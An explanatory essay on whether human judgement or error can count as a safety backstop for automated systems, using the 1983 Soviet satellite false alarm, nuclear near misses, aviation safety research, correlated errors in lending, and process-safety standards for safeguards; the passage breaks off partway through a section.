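# Reliance on human error as a safety backstop for automated systems

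## What a rescue by chance or human error is, shown by the 1983 Soviet false alarm

Automated decision systems are machines or programs that make decisions, or recommend decisions that people normally follow. Examples include an early-warning computer that classifies a flash of light as a missile launch, an autopilot, and an AI agent that can move money between accounts. All such systems sometimes fail, and whoever runs them usually expects something, called the backstop, to stop the resulting harm. The backstop can be a second machine or a valve that closes when the power goes out, but very often it is a person.

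A rescue is any case in which a person or a coincidence stops a machine's failure from causing harm, whether or not anyone planned for it. Some systems include a person by design. Engineers call this person a "human in the loop", someone who must approve the machine's decision or can at least stop it. Other rescues are unplanned, as when an operator disbelieves a screen, skips an instruction or happens to be near the right switch.

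Governments have relied on human rescues even in nuclear warning systems. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, published by the National Security Archive, reports that after an American computer falsely warned of a Soviet attack in November 1979, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable, but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control. The best-known case of a human safeguard at work is the Soviet false alarm of 1983. It is a good first example partly because almost everything in the popular version is open to dispute, including whether it was a rescue.

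### The night of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that ran the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites, Oko ("eye"). Relations with the United States were about as bad as they had ever been. Three weeks before the false alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and NATO was preparing an exercise, Able Archer 83, that Soviet leaders suspected was cover for a real attack.

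Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov told the BBC thirty years later, in *Stanislav Petrov*, that the siren sounded again after a minute for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth, and that the screen changed from "launch" to "missile strike". About 80 technicians and 40 officers were on shift, according to a 2004 interview with him in the Sun Journal, an American newspaper. They jumped up and looked towards his post on the mezzanine, and he shouted into the intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

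The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. The computer classified the satellite data automatically, but operators could also view the picture from the satellite's sensors, and they saw no confirmation of a launch there. Petrov then telephoned his superiors to say the alarm was false. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Pavel Podvig, who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, treats this visual check as central to the incident.

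Popular accounts tend to leave out how much Stanislav Petrov was guessing. He put the odds at 50-50 in several interviews, and told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure. Over the years, he gave several reasons for his decision. His training had taught him that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and ground radars had not detected any missiles. He also told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer would classify it as a missile, and he doubted that anything could pass them all in those conditions.

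The argument from numbers was a good one because it depended on what an attacker would want to do, not on the satellite. The radar argument was much weaker. Radars can only see a missile once it has climbed above the horizon, which is why the Soviet Union wanted satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that radar gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes of warning and that the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. So the radars would also have detected nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov knew this but still trusted the radars more than the satellites, according to an Associated Press interview with him in the Los Angeles Times, *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

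It is harder to say whether Petrov was weighing evidence or refusing to take part. In the Associated Press interview, he dismissed a film's suggestion that he had shrunk from starting a nuclear war, saying he had no time for such thoughts and had only to decide how far to trust the computer. Yet in the same year he told a *Time* reporter that he "didn't want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war" (Shuster, 2017, *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War, Feared History*). He gave both answers in his seventies, recalling a few minutes from his forties, and both may be true. The difference matters because a designer could train other officers to judge when a sensor has failed. An officer who would rather not pass on a warning of war, whatever the sensor shows, is a different kind of safeguard, and his reluctance would be a fault in a real attack.

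### The cause of the alarm

No missiles had left the ground. Sunlight most likely triggered the alarm, despite the satellite's good defences against it.

An infrared sensor in space detects the hot gas behind a rising missile, but sunlight reflected off clouds can look much the same. Forden and colleagues describe two measures the designers took to exclude that sunlight. The satellites flew on elongated orbits that carried each of them to about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, where they viewed the American missile fields sideways, along the edge of the earth. From that angle, a missile appears against the black of space for most of its powered flight. The sensors could also carry a filter that let through only a narrow band of infrared, probably at 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in the exhaust shine brightly at these wavelengths, while the same gases,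 cold, in the atmosphere absorb sunlight. The sideways view helped here too, because reflected sunlight had to travel a long way through the lower atmosphere and lost most of its strength.

On the night of the alarm, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit. Northern Europe, below it, was dark, but the missile fields in Montana were near the line between day and night. Seen from the satellite, the sun was directly behind Malmstrom Air Force Base, and there were probably scattered clouds high above the base. Light reflected from high clouds passes through less of the absorbing air, so the filter gave much less protection. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, clouds and satellite could also line up so that the clouds reflected light in one direction, like mirrors, instead of scattering it in all directions as they normally do. The shallow viewing angle therefore let in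 a great deal of sunlight, although the designers had chosen it to keep sunlight out.

Sunlight reflected from one cloud would explain one reported launch. As the geometry shifted, other clouds reflected the light, and the count rose to five. Because the five reports had a single cause, together they were little stronger as evidence than the first alone, though each new siren must have felt like further confirmation to the people in the bunker. The same problem probably applies to the 28 or 29 checks. If they all used the same satellite signal, as seems likely, a false signal that passed one check had a fair chance of passing the rest.

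Forden and colleagues call their reconstruction a guess, but it agrees with what is known of the Soviet inquiry. According to Podvig, a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister blamed the alarm on software that mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. In an earlier history of the warning system, Podvig wrote that faulty spacecraft and software problems had plagued Oko from the beginning; it had started limited operation in 1978 and gone on full combat duty only in 1982. It was formally accepted in December of that year, so September 1983 was its first autumn equinox on full duty.

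Petrov told Shuster that the cause was like a child playing with a mirror whose light happens to land in the centre of the satellite's eye. In *US and Russia nukes*, a 2004 article in The Christian Science Monitor, he said that a year-long secret inquiry had traced the false readings to a rare but predictable reflection. The second description is more useful because, although the clouds over Montana were a matter of luck, the sun returns to the same place every September, and somebody could have worked out the alignment beforehand.

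The engineers responded by adding a second line of sight. From 1984 the Soviet Union apparently kept an additional satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic, as a backup to the others, so that it could always watch the American missile fields from two very different angles, at least one of them free of reflections. Podvig lists a geostationary warning satellite, Cosmos-1546, launched on 29 March 1984, six months after the alarm. With the second view, a sceptical officer was no longer needed to catch this particular failure. The Soviet warning system was already supposed to combine independent sources. Podvig (1994) describes satellites and radars as two layers meant to complement each other because they work on different physical principles, but adds that the Soviet Union could not follow this idea strictly because it never finished its radar network.

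### The dispute over what Petrov prevented

In the popular account, only Petrov's judgement prevented a false alarm caused by sunlit cloud from starting a nuclear war. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles who later headed the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, made the most serious case for this account. He thought that Soviet leaders would have chosen to retaliate if their own officers had told them an attack was under way and they had only a couple of minutes to decide. He based this view on the mood of the time as much as on procedure, because he believed the whole Soviet state expected an attack in 1983 and had prepared to respond very quickly.

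Podvig disagrees. Petrov was at Serpukhov-15, the command post of a single division. Above it were, in order, the command post of the early-warning army, the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces and the command centre of the General Staff, each of which could assess an alarm for itself. The first alarm seems to have gone up the entire chain automatically, so Petrov could not have held it back, and his verdict followed. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Podvig has found no evidence that anyone there was preparing to treat this one as real.

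Podvig argues that the General Staff could not have launched missiles at once even if it had believed the warning. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command" to switch on the channels that would carry the order, and sending it probably required a conference between the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The General Staff would then have waited for positive proof of an attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Soviet planners had considered launching on warning alone in the late 1960s but decided against it, preferring to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. By the early 1980s they were moving towards a posture in which missiles could be launched while an attack was still going on, but that too depended on detecting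 the first detonations. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig says in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). On his account, the worst result of a mistake that night would have been a preliminary command followed by a long and very unpleasant wait.

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and an expert on Russia's strategic forces, also played down the danger. He told the Associated Press, in the same Los Angeles Times article, that the leadership would have waited for the radars to confirm the attack. In both his account and Podvig's, a satellite alarm alone would not have led to a launch, but Dvorkin's leaders would have had to wait only a quarter of an hour, while Podvig's would have had to be willing to let the first warheads land.

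The disagreement is about whether frightened leaders would have followed the procedure. Podvig can describe that procedure in some detail, but he acknowledges that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents barely exist and that most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In 2000 he, Forden and a third co-author still called the launch arrangements of 1983 unclear. Blair was making a claim about how people behave under extreme pressure, which cannot be disproved by pointing to a written procedure. Still, his scenario requires Soviet leaders, warned of only five missiles, to abandon within minutes a procedure designed so that nobody would need to act on a warning alone. On the present evidence Podvig is more likely to be right. Petrov's report helped his superiors reach the correct conclusion, as Podvig accepts, but they would probably have reached it without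 him.

The word "probably" matters because the three layers above Petrov had the same satellite data he had, and nobody knows what they would have concluded if the officer whose job was to judge that data had confirmed the attack. Podvig still credits Petrov. The Soviet military was proud of its computerised warning system, and Podvig told Korducki that it took "courage and guts" for an officer in such a rigid hierarchy to contradict it.

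### Whether he broke the rules

A deviation is an act that departs from the prescribed procedure, whether it turns out well or badly. Petrov's response to the 1983 false alarm is probably the most famous supposed deviation in the history of automation, but it may not have departed from procedure.

The Arms Control Association, an American organisation that follows nuclear policy, writes that Petrov later said he had defied standard protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. The BBC article calls his conduct a breach of instructions and a dereliction of duty, and says he decided not to report to his superiors, but later says he rang the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction. Both passages can be right only if "not reporting" means not reporting an attack. Petrov also told the BBC that the protocol based the decision on the computer's readings, whatever the radar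 operators might say, and that no rule limited how long he could think before he reported.

According to the Sun Journal, Petrov had written the emergency protocol himself and knew that it required him to call his superiors on the hotline at once and tell them the country was under attack. He called, but told them it was not under attack.

Other accounts make the decision look like ordinary work. Forden and colleagues write that his centre had the task of validating satellite warnings before they went further, which presumably meant he was allowed to find one invalid. Podvig describes the duty officer looking at the evidence and sending his assessment up the line, as duty officers did. According to the list *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* on GlobalSecurity.org, the false data reached the warning system's own command post but never reached the control points that would have received a formal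 warning. The list gives little support for its entries, and it conflicts with Podvig's view that the alarm reached the General Staff.

These versions are not all consistent, and most of them come, directly or indirectly, from one man's memory. Most likely, the written procedure gave great weight to the computer, the job still left the duty officer some room for judgement, and Petrov used all of it. His reprimand fits this reading, because his superiors faulted him for not filling in his logbook during the alarm and did not punish him for judging the alarm false.

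### Three kinds of rescue

The uncertainty about procedure matters beyond this case because people use "rescue" for events that give a designer very different reasons for confidence.

Some rescues happen because a planned check works. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet strike because somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The standard threat assessment required officials to look at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. The same kind of review ended another American false alarm in 1980, which PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* traces to a single failed computer chip. People did the checking in both cases, but they were following a procedure that anyone else in their jobs would have followed too.

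In other rescues, a person departs from the procedure because they think it is wrong in that case. The design doesn't guarantee this, but it isn't pure luck either, since the person's knowledge and temperament make it more or less likely. An organisation can affect the likelihood by hiring people who are willing to doubt their instruments, or by driving them out.

A rescue can also come from a slip or a coincidence, without anyone judging the alarm to be false. A slip is an action that doesn't go as the person intended. For example, an officer who believes the alarm might misdial the hotline in his panic and learn that the radars are clear before he can try again. The failure would stop there without causing harm, but nobody could design a reliable safeguard around such a mistake.

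Petrov's case fits any of the three headings, depending on the account. If his job was to validate warnings and he found one invalid, a planned check worked. If the protocol bound him to the computer's reading, he deviated from it. Chance played a part in either case, as Petrov himself said. He told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders, and that anyone else on duty would have raised the alarm. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he said. That is his opinion of his colleagues, and nobody can test it now, but if he was right, the outcome depended on who was on duty that night.

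Rescues by a literal slip are very rare in the record. In Podvig's survey of Soviet and Russian incidents, several slips and breaches of procedure set off alarms. In January 1978, a commander showing a radar site to a visiting party official ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and the system reported a missile attack from China. In March 1979, a crew let a calibration trajectory go through as a real one. Neither Podvig's survey nor *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* has a case in which a slip stopped an alarm.

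Some of this may reflect what gets recorded. A person who prevents an accident through clumsiness may never find out, or may prefer to keep quiet, and investigators seldom look into harm that did not occur. The true number is therefore higher than the recorded one, though we don't know by how much. Even so, when people speak of human error preventing harm, they nearly always mean a deliberate deviation.

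### Two senses of "error"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "error", which can mean breaking a rule or being wrong, either by believing something false or by doing something that does not suit the facts. The two often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other. If Petrov had confirmed the attack because the protocol told him to go by the computer, he would have been wrong about the missiles without breaking a rule. In the popular account, he broke a rule but was right about the missiles. In Podvig's account, he neither broke a rule nor was wrong, so there was no human error in the bunker. The error lay in the machine, or with the people who had built it and put it on duty.

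In the phrase "saved by human error", "error" can only mean a departure from the rule. Such a departure prevents harm because the person has judged the situation correctly when the rule, or the machine the rule relies on, is wrong.

How people label an act depends heavily on how things turn out. Suppose American missiles had really been on their way, and Petrov had made the same call with the same evidence and the same belief that the odds were even. Investigators would have called it a catastrophic error of judgement by an officer who ignored his instruments. The only differences would have been the weather over Montana and the intentions of the American government, neither of which he could observe.

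It is fairer to judge Petrov's decision by what he knew and what was at stake. If he called the alarm false and was mistaken, the radars would still have picked up the missiles some minutes later, but the leadership would have lost part of its warning time. If he confirmed an attack that was not happening, he would have added human confirmation to a false alarm that was already moving up the chain of command. Before the outcome was known, a careful officer who put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 could reasonably have preferred the first risk. By that standard his decision was sound, and it would have been sound even if it had ended badly.

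Institutions also have their own reasons to choose one label over another. Petrov believed that the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat. Forden and colleagues report his view that the authorities tried to blame human error for the alarm because they would otherwise have had to admit rushing flawed hardware into service. His word is the only evidence for this, and the commission's reported finding about the software is evidence against it. But according to the Sun Journal, a military panel did blame other people. It found numerous further faults in the satellites and blamed assembly technicians in Moldova, and the work moved to Ukraine. Nobody was decorated, likely because, as the Los Angeles Times reports, a reward for Petrov would have drawn attention to the satellites' failure.

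People who list "human error" as a cause in an accident report, or credit a human with a rescue in a news story, have therefore already decided where to place the fault. Anyone who wants to know how often people save automated systems has to check what the procedure required and what the person knew.

### Four views

People who study automation, accidents and weapons draw conflicting lessons from cases like this one. Their positions fall into four groups, though some writers combine views from more than one group.

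The first view is that human judgement, including the willingness to depart from procedure, makes systems safer, because designers cannot foresee everything and people can notice things a machine was not built to account for.

According to the second, a rescue is luck, and an organisation that counts it as a safeguard wrongly concludes from the good outcome that the system was well designed.

The third lets engineers count on human intervention only if the person has a defined task, enough time, clear information and training, and if the engineers realistically estimate how often the person will fail.

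The fourth view is that a human backstop can make a system more dangerous, because designers, managers and operators take less care when they believe somebody will catch the machine's mistakes.

At the end of his life, Petrov did not speak as if he held the first view, though its holders like to cite him. He worried that someone still has to give the order to launch, and "a person can always make a mistake", as he told Shuster.

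## The view that human judgement and deviation make systems safer

People who hold this view often cite Petrov, but their case does not depend on him. It rests mostly on ordinary work, where people deal every day with situations that no procedure covers. They also cite other nuclear scares in which somebody's caution seems to have mattered, and they argue from probability that ten people who make different mistakes can do less harm than one program that makes the same mistake ten times.

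### Filling the gaps in procedures

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, set out the best-known theory behind this view in his 2014 book *Safety-I and Safety-II*. Safety-I is his name for what he takes to be the usual approach, in which an organisation counts accidents and tries to find and remove the cause of each one. This approach assumes that things go right when everyone and everything works as designed, so a worker who varies the procedure is seen as a potential source of failure. Hollnagel thinks this misdescribes most jobs. Conditions keep changing and instructions are always incomplete, so the work people do differs from the work that designers and managers imagine. People adjust, and their adjustments are a large part of why things usually go right. Under Safety-II, organisations would therefore study what goes right as well as what goes wrong.

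In the NASA paper *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to airlines. They point out that fatal accidents are now so rare that a new safety measure could take up to six years to show any effect in the statistics, while millions of uneventful flights go unexamined. The pilots and tower controllers they interviewed could describe problems they had prevented, but saw little reason to report them because they considered adapting to small disturbances part of the job. Flight data shows some of this work, such as one crew resetting the target speed in time to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. Another NASA paper, *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II*, contrasts a few celebrated "heroic saves" with the far more numerous occasions when crews add to safety through routine work.

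The best figures come from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights and note whatever complicates them. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on these audits. The working group included airlines, manufacturers, the pilots' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned and programmed it. Bad weather complicated almost 60% of flights, and aircraft malfunctions complicated 20%. The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risk and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation".

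Crews usually have a checklist for a malfunction, but the cases without one matter most to the argument. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was flying north-west of Perth when a software fault let the flight computer and autopilot use readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The aircraft's documents gave the crew no specific help in recognising or handling this, so they had to rely on their own knowledge and skill. They landed safely. Some of the group's interviewees feared that failures without a checklist were becoming more common, partly because modern avionics are so interconnected that manufacturers struggle to test every combination of faults.

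Jon Holbrook has turned the 20% figure into a striking ratio. P. Barry Butler, president of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, reports it in Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*: between 2007 and 2016, crews dealt with malfunctions nearly 49 million times, or 157,000 times for every accident in which human error played a part. The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. The pilots' union, in ALPA's *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), gives about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. A fifth of those is about 126,000 flights with a malfunction, and if human error contributes to 80% of accidents, dividing by 0.8 gives 157,000. (Butler's total of 266 million flights does not quite fit, since a fifth of that would be 53 million.)

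The ratio does not mean that pilots prevent 157,000 crashes for every one they help to cause. The auditors record a malfunction as a "threat" if it can complicate the flight and might reduce the safety margin, and many such flights would presumably have ended harmlessly with a less attentive crew. Many also end with the crew following a checklist rather than deviating from procedure. Human error also contributes to accidents, and more than 60% of the accident reports that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed listed a manual-handling error as a factor.

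The crew's experience also matters. In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) examined five accidents for the FAA and found that experienced crews made sound and timely decisions, while time pressure and a heavy workload could make a crew's response worse. They call their observations somewhat speculative, and five accidents is a small sample. If they are right, an airline that wants the benefit of human judgement has to pay for experienced crews.

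### Leveson's criticism of Safety-II

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor with 40 years in safety engineering, rejects the contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II. In *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020), she calls Safety-I a straw man and says she has not come across any industry that works that way. Engineers know they cannot foresee everything, and they call what they miss "unknown unknowns". Many design standards already assume that operators will detect and fix failures in hardware and software. On her account, Hollnagel presents as new an idea that engineers have long taken for granted.

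Her more serious objection is practical. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it resembles what industries did long ago, and what some accident-prone ones still do, usually blaming the operators after an accident. She accepts that resilience and flexibility are worth having, but she thinks engineers have to build them into the whole system and that Safety-II focuses almost entirely on how operators behave. Money spent on studying how operators cope with a hazard may not be spent on removing it. Her alternative, Safety-III, updates methods that American aerospace and defence engineers have used since the 1950s.

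Part of the reply is in Hollnagel's book, which ends by recommending that organisations add Safety-II to their existing practices, as Leveson notes with some irritation. Holbrook and colleagues likewise want to define safety by both the presence of desired behaviour and the absence of undesired behaviour. They also give a real example of the thinking that Leveson calls a straw man. In its plans for flying taxis, Uber observed that pilot error was a leading cause of fatal crashes and concluded that operators would want to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. The example does not come from a safety engineer, but the argument is a natural one for anybody who looks only at accidents and so misses the flights that pilots kept safe.

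A harder problem for Safety-II is telling which deviations help. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4% stayed within 300 feet vertically and one mile sideways of the published arrival route. Nearly all the flights must have landed safely. Pilots and controllers may have been sensibly improving on rigid routes, or they may have been careless in a system with plenty of margin. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the flight tracks alone can't show which explanation is right.

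Unstable approaches, in which the aircraft comes in too fast, too high or otherwise outside its limits, raise the same difficulty. Airlines normally tell crews to abandon such an approach and go around. In the audits used by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, crews went around only 3% of the time. In 87% of cases they landed within all limits, and in the other 10% they landed safely but outside some limit, such as slightly too far down the runway. Of the go-arounds, 98% exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. A supporter of Safety-II could say the crews understood the costs of the rule better than the people who wrote it. A critic could say that crews learn to ignore the rule each time they land safely. The outcomes fit both readings, so Leveson's argument is stronger here. Hollnagel is right that such deviations deserve study, but an airline should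 not count them as safeguards until it knows why crews make them and what happens when conditions are worse.

### The record of nuclear near misses

The stakes are higher in nuclear history, but the evidence is thinner. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London think tank Chatham House, examines 13 near misses, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to the standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001–02. It includes only cases in which somebody contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of misjudgement or misperception, so it excludes accidents with the weapons themselves. It also omits the Berlin crisis of 1961, because the escalation there seems to have come from calculated hedging and the study was meant to examine how prudent judgement prevents nuclear use.

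Their main interest is the "human judgment factor", which includes an individual's decision to break protocol and hold back. They conclude that individual decisions, often disobedient ones, have "on several occasions saved the day". They distinguish such prudence from trained judgement. In their account, a prudent person recognises how much is unknown at the time and may disobey an order because of it.

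The most dramatic case cited for this view is the Soviet submarine B-59. In October 1962 it was one of four submarines near Cuba that carried nuclear torpedoes and could fire them without asking Moscow. The American navy was dropping practice depth charges to force submarines to the surface. Washington had told the Soviet government about this, but nobody had told the captains. B-59's radio antennas were damaged, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might already have begun. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled him saying, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, persuaded him to wait for instructions, and the submarine surfaced. Orlov thought the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, had also helped change the captain's mind.

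The rules largely supported Arkhipov, though his case is often told as one of disobedience. As Lewis and colleagues describe the orders, the captains could use nuclear torpedoes if depth charges ruptured the hull, if they came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow told them to. None of these conditions seems to have held. Firing also required the consent of three senior officers on B-59, but only that of the captain and the political officer on the other three boats. So it was Savitsky who came close to deviating from the rules, and a planned check helped to stop him. The story also depends heavily on Orlov's recollections, published 40 years later. No machine had failed. One person talked another out of a mistake, which supports the general case for dissent but is weak evidence on whether people can catch computer errors.

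Gervase Cowell is a better example of disobedience. In 1962 he was head of the British intelligence station in Moscow. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, was to warn of an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls, a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The calls came in November. Cowell guessed correctly that the Soviets had arrested Penkovsky and broken his code, and he did not inform London and Washington, although procedure required it. But the signal also reached Penkovsky's handler at the CIA, who did pass it on. The handler's superiors made further checks, which led to the Soviets catching and expelling an American diplomat. There was no war even though the handler followed procedure, so it is hard to say that Cowell's disobedience prevented one.

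Human judgement matters in nearly all the stories of the other people Lewis and colleagues praise, but a clear refusal to follow a warning or launch procedure is much rarer than the study's wording suggests. Petrov may not have broken a rule at all. Charles Maultsby, an American pilot who strayed over Soviet territory during the Cuban missile crisis, got out by realising where he was. Oleg Gordievsky, who warned the West in 1983 that a NATO exercise was frightening Moscow, was a KGB officer working for British intelligence, so the rule he was breaking was far more serious than any reporting protocol.

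The 13 cases cannot show how often judgement works, because Lewis and colleagues selected them partly to study human judgement and all of them ended without a nuclear explosion. They say that the list may be incomplete, that governments control much of the evidence, and that other interpretations are possible. They do not want to depend on people like Arkhipov. They ask how long such caution can last, and recommend giving leaders more time to decide, to "reduce humanity's reliance on luck and prudent judgment". But they also want armed forces to train people in judgement and in listening to their own intuition.

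### Scattered errors and uniform errors

Hollnagel and the Chatham House researchers both credit people with knowing something that the procedure leaves out. The argument from probability does not require people to be wise, or even more accurate than a machine. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman set out the main idea in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), which deals with programs that select people on arbitrary grounds. They argue that one employer rejecting somebody for no good reason is usually not a serious moral wrong in itself, since the applicant can try elsewhere. It becomes serious when many employers use the same program, or different programs built on the same data, because anyone wrongly rejected then has nowhere else to go.

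Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same creditworthy person is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one program with the same error rate, they all make the same decision, and the chance is one in five. The lenders are equally accurate in both cases, and a creditworthy person who applies to all ten can expect two wrongful refusals on average. Independent errors affect more people, since about 89% of creditworthy applicants will get at least one wrongful refusal, compared with 20% under the single program, but almost none will be refused by all ten lenders.

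This is one of the few settings in which human error, and not just human judgement, can protect people from a machine's mistakes. Suppose all ten lenders use the same program, but at each one a clerk randomly mistypes one refusal in twenty as an approval. An applicant the program wrongly rejects then has a 40% chance of getting a loan somewhere (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the share of good applicants who cannot borrow anywhere falls from 20% to 12%. Creel and Hellman consider adding randomness deliberately for similar reasons. But because the errors are random, a rejected applicant who will never repay has the same 40% chance.

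The figure of one in ten million holds only if lenders' errors are independent, meaning that one lender's wrongful refusal of an applicant does not change the chance that the next lender will also wrongly refuse them. This is a strong assumption, and lenders who read the same credit file do not meet it. If one good applicant in a hundred has a mistake in their file that makes every lender refuse, at least one in a hundred is shut out, roughly 100,000 times the figure under independence.

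Human lenders can also share a prejudice. Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly refuses 92% of good applicants from an unpopular tenth of the population and 12% of other good applicants. The average is still 20%, but even if each lender decides separately, about one good applicant in 23 is now refused by all ten, and nearly all of those applicants are from the unpopular group. Replacing a program with people therefore helps only to the extent that the people differ in which applicants they misjudge.

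Scattered errors are also useful only where one correct decision is enough, as when a borrower needs just one lender to approve a loan. With nuclear weapons, one mistaken launch could start a war. If ten commanders could each fire on their own authority, and each had a 1% chance of misreading a crisis, the chance that at least one would fire is almost 10%. The arrangement on B-59 reduced this danger by requiring three officers to agree, so that any one of them could prevent a launch. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of wrongly agreeing, all three would do so once in 125 crises. But the officers were in the same submarine, had heard the same explosions and had the same damaged radio, so the true protection was probably weaker. The rule would also have let one mistaken officer block a justified order. Most people would readily accept that risk with nuclear torpedoes, but they might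 not accept it for an air-defence system facing a real attack.

### Human control as government policy

Governments have begun to promise each other that people will stay involved in military decisions. In November 2024 the White House announced that President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reportedly went further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the new understanding one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He told CNBC on 20 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", the administration's term for advanced AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military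 actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

China described the talks in more general terms, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

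Whether the promise would protect anyone depends on the missing details. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve a target on a screen is "involved", and so is a commander who sets limits in the morning and lets the machine choose targets all day, but neither has much opportunity to doubt the machine. Nobody has said publicly which military actions count as "major", what information the person must have, or whether an officer who refuses the machine's recommendation will face punishment. Fear of punishment was already a problem in 1962. According to Lewis and colleagues, the captain of B-130, another of the four submarines, ordered his torpedoes readied mainly for show because he feared that the political officer would report him for reluctance.

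American aviation law specifies who may depart from procedure, when and how far. Holbrook and colleagues quote a provision that lets the captain break any rule in the same part of the regulations when an in-flight emergency leaves no time to wait, but only as far as the emergency demands. Neither government has published anything as specific about the Shenzhen agreement.

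## The view that a rescue is luck and cannot count as a safeguard

People who hold this view can agree that Petrov and Arkhipov judged well. They object to counting such judgement as one of a system's safeguards, because nobody arranged for it and nobody can rely on it next time. Weiner (2023) describes the usual account of nuclear near misses, which they want to correct. In that account, deterrence fails "safe": cooler heads prevail, technical safeguards work, and leaders choose not to launch. The near misses then look like rare exceptions that a country must tolerate for its security. Weiner contrasts this account with political scientist Benoît Pelopidas's argument that the same outcomes were luck.

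### Four tests for a safeguard

Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots need a strict definition of a safeguard because their risk estimates depend on it. They estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply that frequency by the chance that each protection layer fails. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop an accident whether or not the others work.

Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) after a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in 2005 and the vapour exploded. In one of the guidance's examples, an operator does a task once a week and makes a particular error one time in a hundred, or about 0.52 times a year. Suppose a single protection layer stands between that error and an overflow, and the layer fails one time in ten. An overflow would then happen about every 19 years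 on average. If the layer were documented but didn't work, an overflow would happen about every two years.

The group wants safeguards to be independent, effective and open to audit. Its detailed requirements amount to four tests: a safeguard must be specified in advance, work the same way each time whoever is on duty, be testable, and be maintained.

A worker might happen to walk past a tank, smell petrol and shut off the flow. Nobody specified this check. The group allows credit for regular inspections if they have a written procedure and operators have time set aside for them, but not for checks that are "occasional and ad hoc". The rescue is also not repeatable, because next time the worker may be on the other side of the site, and a smell alone rarely shows where the leak is. The depot cannot test it the way it tests a valve, by closing it on schedule, because sending workers to sniff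 for petrol at fixed times would replace the lucky rescue with a procedure. Nobody maintains it either. An inspector will notice a corroded valve, but if the depot cuts its night shift from six people to three, the chance that somebody walks past the tank may halve without anyone recording the change.

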